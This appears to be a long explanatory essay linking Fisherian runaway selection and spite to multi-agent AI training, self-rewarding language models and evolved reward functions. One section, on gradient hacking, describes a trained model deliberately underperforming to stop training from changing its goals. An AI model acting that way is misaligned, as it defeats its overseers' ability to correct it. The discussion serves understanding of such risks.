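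Miller and Todd then added natural selection. Individuals in the south-west corner were the most likely to become candidate parents, and those in the north-east the least likely. The population took about 200 generations to reach the south-west corner when the arrows initially pointed north-east, and got there within 50 when they initially pointed towards the corner. In both runs the population stayed for many generations and then left. In the first run, the arrows pointed in all directions by generation 378, most pointed north by about generation 400, and the population had moved well away from the corner by generation 450.

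So the traits were arbitrary. They depended on where the arrows happened to point, and the population gave up the best available traits even though its environment had not changed.

The simulation's design made this outcome more likely, though. Miller and Todd set a minimum length for the arrows to stop the preferences from shrinking until individuals just wanted mates like their parents. Individuals therefore always preferred mates at least slightly different from their parents, although the arrows' direction, and their length above the minimum, could evolve. Searching also carried no penalty for a mother unless she failed 500 times in a row, whereas in Lande's model even a small fitness penalty for choosing slowly removes the ornament. The population was also only 100, so chance had more influence than it would among 100,000.

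In *Biodiversity through sexual selection*, Todd and Miller ran the same kind of simulation five times for 1,000 generations, without natural selection and with arrows that started in random directions. They argue that mate preferences create fitness peaks, which move as the preferences change. They see this as useful because the moving peaks can lead a population away from a mediocre design it has settled on, and it may then find a better one. Engineers who breed designs by simulated evolution also have populations that get stuck on mediocre designs. But the simulations show a population leaving the best design on the map too, and nothing in the preferences depends on whether the design being left is mediocre or the best.

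### Evolving songs

*Computational Evolutionary Musicology* (Miranda and Todd, 2007) describes a 1999 model in which Peter Todd and Gregory Werner applied the idea to music. Each male had a tune of 32 notes, drawn from 24 pitches. Each female had a table of how likely she thought each pitch was to follow any given pitch. She listened to a fixed number of randomly chosen males and mated with the one whose tune she scored highest. Every female had one child per generation, which inherited a mixture of both parents' tunes and tables. A third of the population then died at random, so a tune had no effect on survival.

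Of the scoring rules that Todd and Werner tried, the most interesting results came from one that rewarded surprise. If $T(a,b)$ is the probability that a female gives to pitch $b$ following pitch $a$, the step from $a$ to $b$ earns

$$\max_k T(a,k) - T(a,b).$$

Suppose a female expects E after A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.1. A male who sings A and then C scores the difference, 0.7, for that step, and one who sings A and then E scores nothing. A random tune does poorly because she has no strong expectation about what follows many of its notes. If she thinks all 24 pitches are equally likely to come next, none can surprise her. A successful male has to sing notes that make her strongly expect a particular next note, and then sing a different one.

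In *Too many love songs* (1997), Werner and Todd's simulated males evolved structured melodies, and the population's tunes stayed varied and continually replaced one another. According to the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography's summary, variety and the rate of innovation were greatest when females combined inherited song preferences with a desire for surprise. Both also increased when females chose from a small pool of males.

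In this model too, females chose mates by inherited tastes, and tastes and tunes changed together. The particular melodies were arbitrary, since a tune's only use was to attract females. But the females' taste for surprise was built in and their first tables came from folk tunes, so the population's preferences did not evolve from scratch. Tunes also could not become extreme without limit, because a 32-note tune has 31 steps and each could earn at most 1. Tunes kept changing, whereas a tail under runaway selection grows in one direction.

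### Conventions between partners trained together

Agents that learn to cooperate can also come to persist in arbitrary behaviour. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions, such as driving on the left, as self-sustaining regularities that solve coordination problems with several possible solutions.

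*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever, and both get a point if they pull the same one. Strangers can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average. Two copies of an agent trained by self-play soon learn to pull the same lever and earn 1 point. The choice of lever is an accident of training, so agents from different training runs will usually pull different levers.

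The replicator equation shows how such an accident grows. Let $x_i$ be the probability that an agent pulls lever $i$. The average payoff of lever $i$ is also $x_i$, because that is the chance that the partner pulls it too. If one lever has a share of 11% and the other nine have about 9.9% each, the first lever's payoff is 0.11 and the average payoff is about 0.10. Its share therefore grows, which raises its payoff further. This is positive frequency dependence, as in Fisher's argument.

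In real games, agents trained together can develop subtler conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards but their own and give hints to help the team play cards in the right order. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a player that learns through self-play to hint "blue" to tell its partner to play the leftmost card. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that agents in a simulated kitchen learned to signal by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, they stalled completely or kept delivering the wrong dish.

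Researchers measure the problem by comparing agents' scores in self-play, where they play with the partners they trained with, with their scores in cross-play, where they play with agents from other training runs. If the score is much lower in cross-play, the agents were relying on arbitrary conventions.

Conventions resemble runaway traits in that an action is rewarded because of how the partner responds, the partner's response is learned, and the two change together. As with Lande's separated populations, agents from different runs can end up unable to pair. The main difference is that a convention doesn't keep growing, since an agent can't do more than pull lever 3 every time. The blue hint also helps its own team to win, whereas a longer tail makes the peacock less likely to survive. A convention does harm only when agents meet partners they didn't train with, so training doesn't remove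 it.

### Training agents to avoid private conventions

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, has each agent train with a partner that has relabelled the game at random. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right].$$

Here $J$ is the team's expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as swapping two identical levers.

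Suppose that one of the ten levers pays 0.9 and the other nine pay 1. An agent that has settled on one of the nine will match its relabelled partner one time in nine, and earn 0.11 on average. Relabelling cannot swap the 0.9 lever with any other, so two agents that choose it always match and earn 0.9. Other-play therefore picks the 0.9 lever, which self-play would never choose. In Hanabi, agents trained with other-play scored higher with independently trained agents than self-play agents did, and in preliminary tests they also did better with people.

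The method needs a list of the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that these are computationally hard to find, so they instead trained a ladder of agents at the same time, each learning to play with the one below. With unfamiliar partners, including a bot meant to play like a person, these agents did about as well as agents trained by other methods.

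Other-play also assumes that both designers use it, and two designers may write different code for the same method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such differences matter. They built 22 implementations of other-play for the cooperative game Yokai, trained each from 8 random starts, and discarded the 11 that played poorly even with their own partners. Pairs of agents from the same implementation but different starts scored 4.89 on average, and pairs from different implementations scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Independently written versions can therefore be compatible, at least in one game and with one learning algorithm. In most layouts of the kitchen game, though, agents trained with other-play still played far worse with strangers than with their own partners.

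A simpler remedy is to reward agents for acting unpredictably during training. In the lever game, give each lever a bonus of $-\tau \ln x_i$, which is larger for rarely used levers, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the bonus. A small lead for one of $n$ identical levers then grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{n} - \tau.$$

With ten levers, the lead grows if $\tau$ is below 0.1 and shrinks if it is above. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result for cooperative games. With a large enough entropy bonus, an idealised form of training reaches the same policy from any starting point, so agents do as well with agents trained separately as with their own training partners.

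With ten identical levers, a strong entropy bonus leaves the agents choosing at random, so they do equally poorly with strangers and partners. If one lever pays 0.9, they pull it slightly less often than the others, so the bonus doesn't lead them to the solution that other-play finds. Forkel and colleagues also give games in which their method misses the best compatible policy. In Hanabi, however, it gave the best cross-play between training runs so far, helped by removing the randomness from the policies after training.

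*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports another approach, which trains one agent with itself in a huge number of automatically generated kitchens. That agent cooperated better with unfamiliar partners and with people than agents given many partners through population-based training. One likely reason is that a signal that depends on a particular counter is useless in kitchens without it.

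### Language models that judge their own text

A language model can write answers and judge them, so it can supply both a trait and a preference. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a Llama 2 model write several answers to each prompt and score them on a five-point scale. They trained the model to favour its highest-scoring answers over its lowest-scoring ones, and repeated the process with the new model.

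Here selection acts on answers, and one network both writes them and chooses among them. Training the network on its own choices can change which answers it prefers, even if nobody trains it to judge. This resembles indirect selection on choosy hens, in which genes for choosiness became more common because they occurred together with genes for long tails. In the network, the link would come from shared weights. Experiments would have to show whether that link is strong, or even positive, because learning to write longer answers need not make a model score long answers higher.

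Between the first and third versions of Yuan and colleagues' model, the average answer more than doubled in length, and the model's judgements came to agree slightly more with human rankings. The closer agreement is mild evidence against a runaway, which would be expected to make the model's judgements drift away from human preferences. However, the process had run for only a couple of rounds. The longer answers may also have been better.

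A follow-up led by Tianhao Wu, also in 2024, trained the model's judging too. The model rated its own judgements, and the better ones were used as training data, so the preference changes directly as well as through the shared weights. The researchers added a rule that favoured shorter answers among those with similar scores, because judges of this kind tend to reward length.

Other experiments measured whether models favour text like their own. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 tended to score their own summaries above those of other writers. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, this preference rose or fell roughly in proportion. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues had models choose between items, such as products, based on their descriptions. The models picked the item with a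 model-written description more often than people did.

These results show a preference that correlates with a model's own style, which is one component of a runaway. They come from single comparisons, so they cannot show whether the preference grows as models train on it. To test that, researchers could save a copy of the judge from each round, then have every copy and a group of human readers score the same set of texts. In a runaway, later judges would give higher scores to texts with whatever trait had been increasing in the model's answers, such as length or the use of a particular phrase, while the human scores stayed the same.

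### Does runaway selection resemble gradient hacking?

In *gradient hacking*, a trained model with a goal of its own steers its training to protect that goal, for instance by deliberately doing worse whenever training starts to change what it wants. In the LessWrong post *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, Ryan Kidd argues that a runaway of this kind is not an example, because no agent in the peacock's history chose large tails in order to influence evolution.

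Kidd nevertheless sees a resemblance between gradient hacking and the evolution of the peacock's tail. Peahens at first prefer large tails as an easily visible sign of health, but selection for large tails then overrides selection for health. A smaller tail would help a male survive, but selection by peahens hides that advantage. Kidd suggests that something similar to gradient hacking might therefore arise without any scheming, and that one should not assume a trait dominates in an AI system because it is useful. He advises making the outside penalty for an unwanted trait stronger than whatever pressure favours it.

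He also points out that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, differs in having no population, since it adjusts one network step by step to reduce its errors. The difference is real for a network trained on fixed data, where nothing in the process makes choices. It matters less for a model that trains on its own judgements, because a batch of sampled answers acts as a population, and shared weights may link a trait to the preference for it. The lack of a chooser seems a better reason than the lack of a population to expect no runaway in ordinary training.

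One commenter doubted that runaways make sense. Suppose a trait $X$ is best for survival at 0, but most females currently prefer males with $X = 0.5$. A female who wants attractive sons should choose 0.5, and one who also wants them to survive should choose slightly less. Each generation would then prefer a smaller value than the last, which is negative feedback. Kidd replied that a strong preference might carry the population past the best value for a while, or that a larger $X$ might remain a good sign of health among the males that females meet. The commenter accepted that an overshoot was possible but expected selection to reverse it.

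A cost to the trait gives negative feedback. In Lande's model this is the term $G/\omega^2$, and a runaway happens only if the covariance $B$ is larger. The argument that negative feedback always prevents a runaway depends on females preferring a fixed value of the trait, and simulations with that kind of preference did not meet Lande's conditions for a runaway either. The argument fails if females prefer whichever male has the larger trait, because the value they prefer then increases as the males' trait does. Miller and Todd's preference arrows also shifted with the population, because they started from a parent's traits instead of a fixed point on the map.

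The same distinction applies to language models used as judges. A judge that scores each answer against a fixed description of a good answer can mark one down for being too long or too flattering, but a judge that only picks the better of two answers can keep preferring the longer or more flattering one, however long or flattering both have become.

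## Why relative fitness can reward harming rivals

An agent can leave more copies by making its rivals do worse, as well as by playing better or having a trait that others prefer. Suppose five agents have 10 points each, and a breeder hands out copies in proportion to points. One agent then spends a point to destroy 10 of another agent's points. It now has only 9 points, but the total has fallen to 39, so its share of the copies rises from 20% to 23%. The three bystanders do even better, with 26% each. But the victim gets no copies, so the combined share of agents that don't harm others falls from 80% to 77%.

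Maynard Smith's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy does not capture this effect because it assumes an infinite population, where one mutant cannot change what the others earn on average. In a finite population, the others sometimes meet the mutant, but the mutant never meets itself. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, therefore revised the definition so that a strategy is stable if a lone mutant cannot earn more than the players who use the strategy. Under this definition, a mutant strategy can spread even if the mutant earns less than it would have without mutating.

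### When harm pays

Suppose one agent in a population of $N$ pays $c$ to cost a single rival $d$. Its own score falls by $c$, and the average score of its $N-1$ rivals falls by $d/(N-1)$. The agent gains on them when

$$\frac{d}{N-1} > c.$$

Suppose an agent gives up $c$ of its own fitness to lower one rival's by $10c$. In a population of 5, the rivals' average fitness falls by $2.5c$, so the agent gains relative to them. In a population of 30, their average falls by only $0.34c$, so the agent loses relative to them. The agent breaks even in a population of 11.

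The condition that favors harming a rival, $d/(N-1) > c$, stays the same as the habit spreads. Suppose $M$ of the $N$ agents each give up $c$ points to make one rival, picked at random, lose $d$ points. An agent with the habit has $M-1$ possible attackers, and an agent without it has $M$. The agent without the habit therefore loses $d/(N-1)$ more to attacks on average, but saves $c$. If selection favors the first mutant that harms a rival, it will spread the habit through the whole population. With $c=1$ and $d=10$, every agent then ends up 11 points worse off on average than when nobody harmed anyone.

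An act that lowers the actor's fitness by $c$ and every rival's by $d$ raises the actor's fitness relative to the rivals' average whenever $d$ exceeds $c$, however large the population is. If all $N$ agents do it, each loses $c + (N-1)d$.

### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms make the same product, and the margin on each unit (its price minus its cost) is 12 minus the firms' total output. A firm that produces $q$ against a rival that produces $q'$ earns $q(12 - q - q')$. It earns most by producing $(12-q')/2$, so if both firms do this, each produces 4 and earns 16. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

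Now one firm raises its output to 6. The margin falls from 4 to 2, so this firm earns 12 and its rival earns 8. Its profit has fallen by 4 and its rival's by 8. If the more profitable firm expands or attracts imitators, the higher output spreads. When both firms produce 6, the margin is zero and neither firm makes a profit.

The difference between the two profits is

$$(q-q')(12-q-q') = (12q - q^2) - (12q' - q'^2).$$

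A firm's profit relative to its rival's is largest at $q=6$, whatever the rival does. If one firm cut its output back to 4, it would earn 8 instead of nothing, but its rival would earn 12. Selection on relative profit therefore keeps both firms at 6.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this kind of behaviour to challenge Friedman's conjecture that surviving firms are those that maximise profit. The conjecture can fail when firms have market power, meaning their decisions affect the market price. A firm that gives up some profit may lower its own chance of survival and still be more likely to survive than its competitors.

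The loss can be larger in other games. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) gives a two-player game in which both players get 4 points if they choose A and nothing if they choose B. If they choose differently, the A player gets 1 and the B player gets 2. Each player earns more by choosing A whatever the other does, yet B is the only stable strategy in a population of two, because B scores more than A when they meet. The result depends on there being only two players, since with three, a lone B earns 2 points per game while the two A players average 2.5.

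Duersch and colleagues also prove that a two-player game with finitely many strategies has a stable strategy of this kind unless every strategy earns less than some other strategy when the two meet. The game of payoff differences then works like rock-paper-scissors.

When two bidders compete for a prize of 100, both pay their bids, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total, each bids 25 in Nash equilibrium. Selection in a population of two raises each bid to 50, so the two bids together equal the whole prize. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that when entry is costly, finite-population selection makes players enter more often and exert more effort than in Nash equilibrium, and their total spending can exceed the value of the prize. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's idea to small groups, such as neighbouring countries.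 In its model, evolved preferences lead players to reject some peaceful divisions of resources that they would accept in Nash equilibrium.

### Hamilton's rule and spite

In 1970, the biologist William Hamilton asked whether an animal would ever harm itself in order to harm another more. He had already explained why animals help their relatives. According to *Hamilton's rule*, selection favours an act that costs the actor $C$ and gives another animal $B$ when

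$$RB > C.$$

$R$ is their relatedness, which *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives as

$$R = \frac{Q-\bar Q}{1-\bar Q},$$

where $Q$ is the chance that the two carry the same version of a gene and $\bar Q$ is the chance for two random members of the population. *Sperm Sociality* gives the example of a gene with two equally common versions. Two unrelated people have the same version with probability 1/2, and two sisters with probability 3/4, so the relatedness of sisters is 1/2. A woman's help to her sister can therefore spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

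Relatedness is negative when two animals are less alike than average. An animal's relatedness to the whole population, including itself, must be zero. It is related to itself by 1, so its average relatedness $R$ to the other $N-1$ members satisfies

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}R = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = -\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

Substituting this into Hamilton's rule with $B=-d$, where $d$ is the harm, gives the harm condition again. Hamilton called harm of this kind the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". He thought it would evolve only in tiny populations, which soon die out anyway.

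Biologists disagree about whether to call this spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, reserve the word for acts that leave the actor with fewer surviving offspring. In the example with five agents, the attacker lost a point but gained copies because it had less competition, so they would call the act selfish. Others count only the immediate cost, so they would call it spite. The distinction affects predictions about who gets harmed. Selfish harm can be aimed at anyone, as long as the attacker gets enough of the benefit from reduced competition. Spite in the strict sense requires the actor to single out non-relatives, so that its relatives benefit.

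Patel and colleagues apply this to *super-territories*, territories larger than an animal needs. Some biologists had explained them as spite against the animals they exclude. In Patel and colleagues' model, the territory size that evolves is inversely proportional to population size, and the owner benefits directly because its offspring face less competition for space.

### Who competes with whom

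The relevant population is the set of agents competing for the same places in the next generation, which may be much smaller than the whole species. Gardner and West showed in *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) that spite can evolve under less restrictive conditions than biologists had assumed, partly because competition is often local.

Suppose 100 firms compete in pairs in 50 separate markets. One firm produces 6 and the others each produce 4. That firm earns 12, its rival earns 8, and the other 98 firms earn 16 each. The firm that produces 6 survives if selection keeps the more profitable firm in each market, but it ranks next to last if selection compares all 100 firms.

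Most cases lie in between. Let $a$ be the share of competition that is local, and compare each firm with a standard that gives weight $a$ to the average profit in its own market and $1-a$ to the average in the whole population. With very many markets, the firm that produces 6 is above the standard when

$$12 > 10a + 16(1-a),$$

which means that $a$ must exceed 2/3. A smaller increase in output pays at lower values of $a$. Local competition also makes it harder for altruism to evolve, because a group that does well by helping its members cannot use this success to displace other groups.

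Many bacteria make *bacteriocins*, toxins that kill other members of their own species. Clones of the producer are immune, and in some species the cell has to die to release the toxin. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, gives the relatedness of a producer to its victims as

$$R = -\frac{ak}{1-ak},$$

where $k$ is the share of the local group that are the producer's clones. If half the group are clones and all competition is local, $R$ is −1, so it pays a cell to lose one unit of fitness to destroy slightly more than one. If half of the competition is local, the harm has to be more than three times the cost. If none is, toxin production doesn't pay at all.

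In some species of fig wasp, males hatch, mate and die inside a single fig, and have jaws that can cut off a rival's head. Patel and colleagues cite evidence that fights are much more intense in figs with fewer males, as the harm condition predicts. If the males spare their brothers, the fighting could be spite in the strict sense, but Gardner noted that nobody had tested whether they do.

Selection can reward harm even in a large population if it compares only the two agents that have just met. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, simulated 1,000 hawks and doves competing for a prize of 0.4, where an injury reduced an agent's payoff by 0.6. After each contest, the agent with the lower score might switch to the other's type. Each score combined the agent's average payoff in the population with its payoff from that contest, which had weight $\alpha$.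 With $\alpha = 0$, the population settled at 667 hawks, as the ordinary replicator equation predicts. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it settled at 815, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ or 0.4 all the doves disappeared. When hawks are very common, a hawk earns less on average than a dove, but it earns more in every contest between the two.

### Larger populations and closer relatives

The reward for harming a single rival shrinks as the population grows. In the hawk–dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury of 4, a finite population evolves to play hawk with probability $N/(2(N-2))$, when this is at most 1. The probability is 51% in a population of 100, 62.5% in a population of 10 and 100% in a population of 4. According to Neill's *Evolutionary stability for large populations* (2004), Schaffer also found that the difference from an infinite population disappears as the population grows.

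Neill also found exceptions. Suppose the common strategy earns 2 against itself, a mutant also earns 2 against it, and the common strategy earns nothing against the mutant. A lone mutant earns 2, and the others earn slightly less because they sometimes meet it. Harming a rival without lowering one's own score gives an advantage in any finite population, because $d/(N-1)$ is always above zero. In Neill's example, mutants earn −1 against each other, so their advantage disappears when there are three of them. The advantage is also tiny in a large population. Reducing one rival's score by 10 points when there are 1,000 rivals lowers their average by 0.01, which random differences in score would usually hide.

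Selection can also favor helping when rivals are related. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) studies markets in which each firm gives its rival's profit a weight $r$ relative to its own. In the two-firm example, each firm produces $12/(3+r)$. If the firms in a population of $N$ play one another in pairs and selection compares them all, the weight that evolves is $-1/(N-1)$. For relatives that compete with a large outside population, it equals their relatedness.

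| Weight on the rival's profit | When it applies | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | population of 2 | 6 | 0 |
| −1/3 | population of 4 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| −0.1 | population of 11 | 4.14 | 15.4 |
| 0 | endless population | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | full siblings | 3.43 | 17.6 |
| 1 | identical copies | 3 | 18 |

Caring about others doesn't always help them. Milchtaich describes a market with an unusual demand curve in which a little altruism lowers both firms' profits, but only at an unstable equilibrium. At a stable one, more altruism raises the firms' profits or leaves them unchanged.

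Copies of one AI model are the limiting case, with a relatedness of 1. A change to the model's weights affects all its copies, so a change that makes them harm one another lowers the model's total score. If the model competes with others on that total, selection will remove the change. But relatedness depends on the comparison group. If every agent in the population is an identical copy, $Q$ and $\bar Q$ are both 1, the formula gives 0/0, and there is no variation for selection to act on. A recent common ancestor is also not enough to make agents helpful in population-based training. When one agent's descendants take over the population, $\bar Q$ rises along with $Q$, and any new mutant is again less related to its rivals than to itself.

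A breeder can also select whole teams by their total score. Harming a team-mate then lowers the team's score by $c+d$, so it never helps. Harming another team still can, and a smaller harm is enough because there are fewer teams than agents. With 30 agents ranked individually, a harm of $10c$ to one rival doesn't help the agent that inflicts it. If the breeder divides them into six teams of five and copies the best teams, the same harm to another team lowers the average score of the five rival teams by $2c$, which is more than the $c$ that the harmer's own team loses.

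### Rewards based on shared genes

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built relatedness into agents' reward functions. They gave each agent a string of six artificial genes, each with two variants, and created one agent for each of the 64 possible strings. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives its opponent $b$. Each agent learned a separate response to each opponent, but could not see the opponent's genes. Its reward was

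$$r^* = P_{\text{own}} + h\,P_{\text{opponent}},$$

where $P$ is a player's payoff and $h$ is the fraction of genes that the two share. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents for which $h$ was greater than $c/b$, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When they received only their own payoffs, they always defected.

This result mostly confirms that the learning worked. Cooperating changes the reward by $hb - c$, so an agent that maximises its reward has to follow the rule. Rosseau and colleagues did not let the agents reproduce or die, so the experiment cannot show whether selection would favour such a reward function.

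The fraction $h$ also differs from Hamilton's relatedness, because it is never negative. Two random strings share half their genes on average, so the relatedness of two agents is

$$R = \frac{h-\tfrac12}{1-\tfrac12} = 2h-1.$$

An opponent that shares one gene out of six has $h=1/6$ but $R=-2/3$. If cooperating gives the opponent ten times what the agent loses, the reward favours helping this opponent, but in a population of fixed size, Hamilton's rule would favour harming it.

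In a second experiment, agents played mostly within communities that had the same genes, and each agent used one strategy against everybody. Cooperation was more common when there were fewer links between communities and when the benefit was larger relative to the cost. Some agents cooperated even without the gene-based reward.

Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to Neural MMO, a simulated world where agents gather food and fight. They expect scarce resources to make agents favour close relatives over distant ones, and give an example in which agents cooperate only if they share more than half their genes. Scarcity would bring the reward closer to Hamilton's rule, because food that helps one agent would then be unavailable to another.

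### Ranking AI agents

When AI agents take a fixed test separately, as the translation networks did in population-based training, they cannot lower each other's scores, so ranking them doesn't reward harming rivals, even in a small population.

In a *zero-sum* game such as chess or tag, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the strategy that earns the most also gives the biggest lead. Schaffer's effect requires a game in which both players can gain or lose together, such as trading, negotiating or sharing equipment.

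Suppose ten coding agents share a server, and a breeder copies those that finish the most tasks. Each finishes 50. One agent then floods the server with requests, which reduces its own total by one task and every other agent's by two. It finishes 49 tasks and the others finish 48, so the breeder copies it and flooding spreads. When all ten flood the server, each finishes 31. Giving each agent its own server would prevent this, but adding more agents to the shared one would not, because flooding slows every rival.

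If agents meet in pairs and a mutated copy of the winner replaces the loser, an agent benefits from harming its opponent whenever this lowers the opponent's payoff more than its own, as in Morgan and Steiglitz's simulation. Scoring each agent on its average payoff against many opponents makes harming any one of them less useful.

A cut-off in the ranking can make harming a rival beneficial even when the harm condition isn't met. Suppose a breeder deletes the lowest-scoring of 30 agents, and the bottom two have 50 and 51 points. If the last agent gives up one point to reduce the other's score by three, they end up with 49 and 48, and the breeder deletes the other agent. Under the harm condition, giving up $c$ to reduce a single rival's score by $3c$ benefits an agent only in a population of three or fewer, but that condition assumes that copies depend on average scores. To benefit from the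 cut-off, the agent has to harm the right rival, and if it picked its victim at random, it would have only a 1 in 29 chance of hitting the one just above it.

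## Experiments that let agents' rewards evolve

An agent might flood a shared server because it dislikes its rivals' success or because it likes something else that flooding happens to bring. Selection acts on behavior, so either motive could spread. To find out which does, researchers can let the agents' reward functions mutate, breed the agents for many generations, and inspect the survivors' reward functions.

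A wish to outdo others would appear in a reward function as a term for how the others are doing. In a simple version, an agent that receives $x$ while the others receive $\bar x$ on average gets the reward

$$r = x + \lambda \bar x .$$

Suppose the agent has 5 apples and the others have 8 on average. If $\lambda$ is 0, its reward is 5, whatever the others have. If $\lambda$ is −1, its reward is −3, and destroying one of each rival's apples raises its reward as much as picking one for itself. If $\lambda$ is positive, its reward rises when the others do well. If the average is taken over the rest of the population, an agent whose reward exactly matched its relative fitness would have a $\lambda$ of −1.

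An experiment can find such a motive only if the reward function can represent it. If only rewards for food and movement can evolve, the surviving agents won't be envious, even if selection would have favoured envy.

### Rewards that stand in for winning

In capture the flag, each agent had its own weight for each of the 13 kinds of event the game registers. Eight are good for the agent's team, such as picking up the opponents' flag or tagging an opponent, and five are bad, such as a flag capture by the opponents. Jaderberg and colleagues started every agent with positive weights for the good events and negative weights for the bad ones, with random sizes between 0.1 and 10.

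Winning determined which reward weights spread. The researchers periodically paired two agents and used match results to estimate how likely a team of copies of the first was to beat a team of copies of the second. If the estimate exceeded 70%, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, hyperparameters and reward weights. Each copied weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and at least 1,000 games had to pass before the next change. Training lasted about 450,000 games, so a weight could mutate at most about 22 times on average.

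The paper plots three of the 13 weights over training. The weight for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later shrank. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for when opponents captured the flag both doubled in relative size. Agents also defended their own base more often late in training, which fits the larger penalty.

For comparison, the researchers trained a population with the fixed points of the original game, which gives 6 for a capture, 1 or 2 for tagging an opponent, and nothing for what the opponents do. They tested both kinds of agent on "fetch", which is capture the flag without opponents. Agents with evolved rewards averaged 23 flags per match, while agents with the same network design and fixed points averaged 14. Agents with evolved rewards and a more elaborate network averaged 37, compared with 44 for similar agents trained only on fetch. So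 rewards that evolved through competition also worked well without opponents, at least in a task that is half of the original game.

These reward functions could make an agent want to outdo others, since it lost reward whenever the opponents captured a flag. If captures by either side had equal and opposite weights, a 3–0 win would be worth the same as a 5–2 win. But the researchers chose the signs of the weights, and multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 never changes its sign, so no agent could have come to like its opponents' captures. Capture the flag is also zero-sum, so wanting to win is the same as wanting the opponents to lose. And since a losing agent copied the other's network along with its reward weights, a weight could spread merely because it came with a skilful network.

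### Rewards for other players' apples

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, gave agents a reward function with room for both envy and generosity. Each agent received its own reward from the game plus an extra amount that a tiny neural network computed from the recent rewards of all five players:

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{game}} + v_1\,\sigma(w_1 \cdot f + b_1) + v_2\,\sigma(w_2 \cdot f + b_2).$$

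$f$ lists how much each player has recently received, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. An apple's contribution to $f$ halves about every 27 steps. The weights $v$ and $w$ and the constants $b$ could all evolve. If the first unit adds up the other players' apples, a positive $v_1$ rewards the agent for their gains and a negative $v_1$ penalizes it for them. Mutations added or subtracted 0.1, so these parameters could change sign, unlike the capture-the-flag weights.

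The agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a distant water source, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow more slowly when fewer apples remain nearby, and not at all when none remain, so fast picking ruins the orchard. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to tag another player, who then lost 50 points.

Each population had 50 agents, with five in each game. Wang and colleagues normally selected each agent on its own average score, but varied how they grouped agents into games and how they assigned reward networks. Under assortative matching, they grouped agents that had recently been about equally cooperative. They measured cooperation in Cleanup by how often an agent cleaned, and in Harvest by how far its score fell below the group's average.

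| Matching | Extra reward | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | Each agent's own network | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | No better |
| Assortative | Each agent's own network | Very high in both |
| Random | One network shared by all five players | About as high as the row above |

In the last row, the researchers also evolved the shared reward networks in a separate population and selected them on the total score of all five players. They still used each player's own score to select the networks that controlled behaviour.

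Suppose that a spell of cleaning makes the cleaner miss 10 apples and gives each of the five players 4 more. The cleaner loses 6 overall, the other four gain 4 each, and the group gains 10. If the researchers select agents on their own scores and match them at random, a reward network that makes its owner clean loses out to the networks of the other four. If one network steers all five players, it gets credit for the whole gain of 10. Assortative matching also favors cleaning, because five cleaners who play together each gain 10. Without an extra reward, however, agents learn to pick apples instead of cleaning, so there are no cleaners to group.

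The final weights differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two units had almost no effect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents simply found other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, $v_1$ and $v_2$ were large and had opposite signs, which can make an agent like other players' gains up to a point and dislike them beyond it. For example, $S - 2\,\sigma(S-10)$ rises until the other players' total $S$ reaches 10 and then falls. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents in Harvest needed a motive to stop others from taking too many apples.

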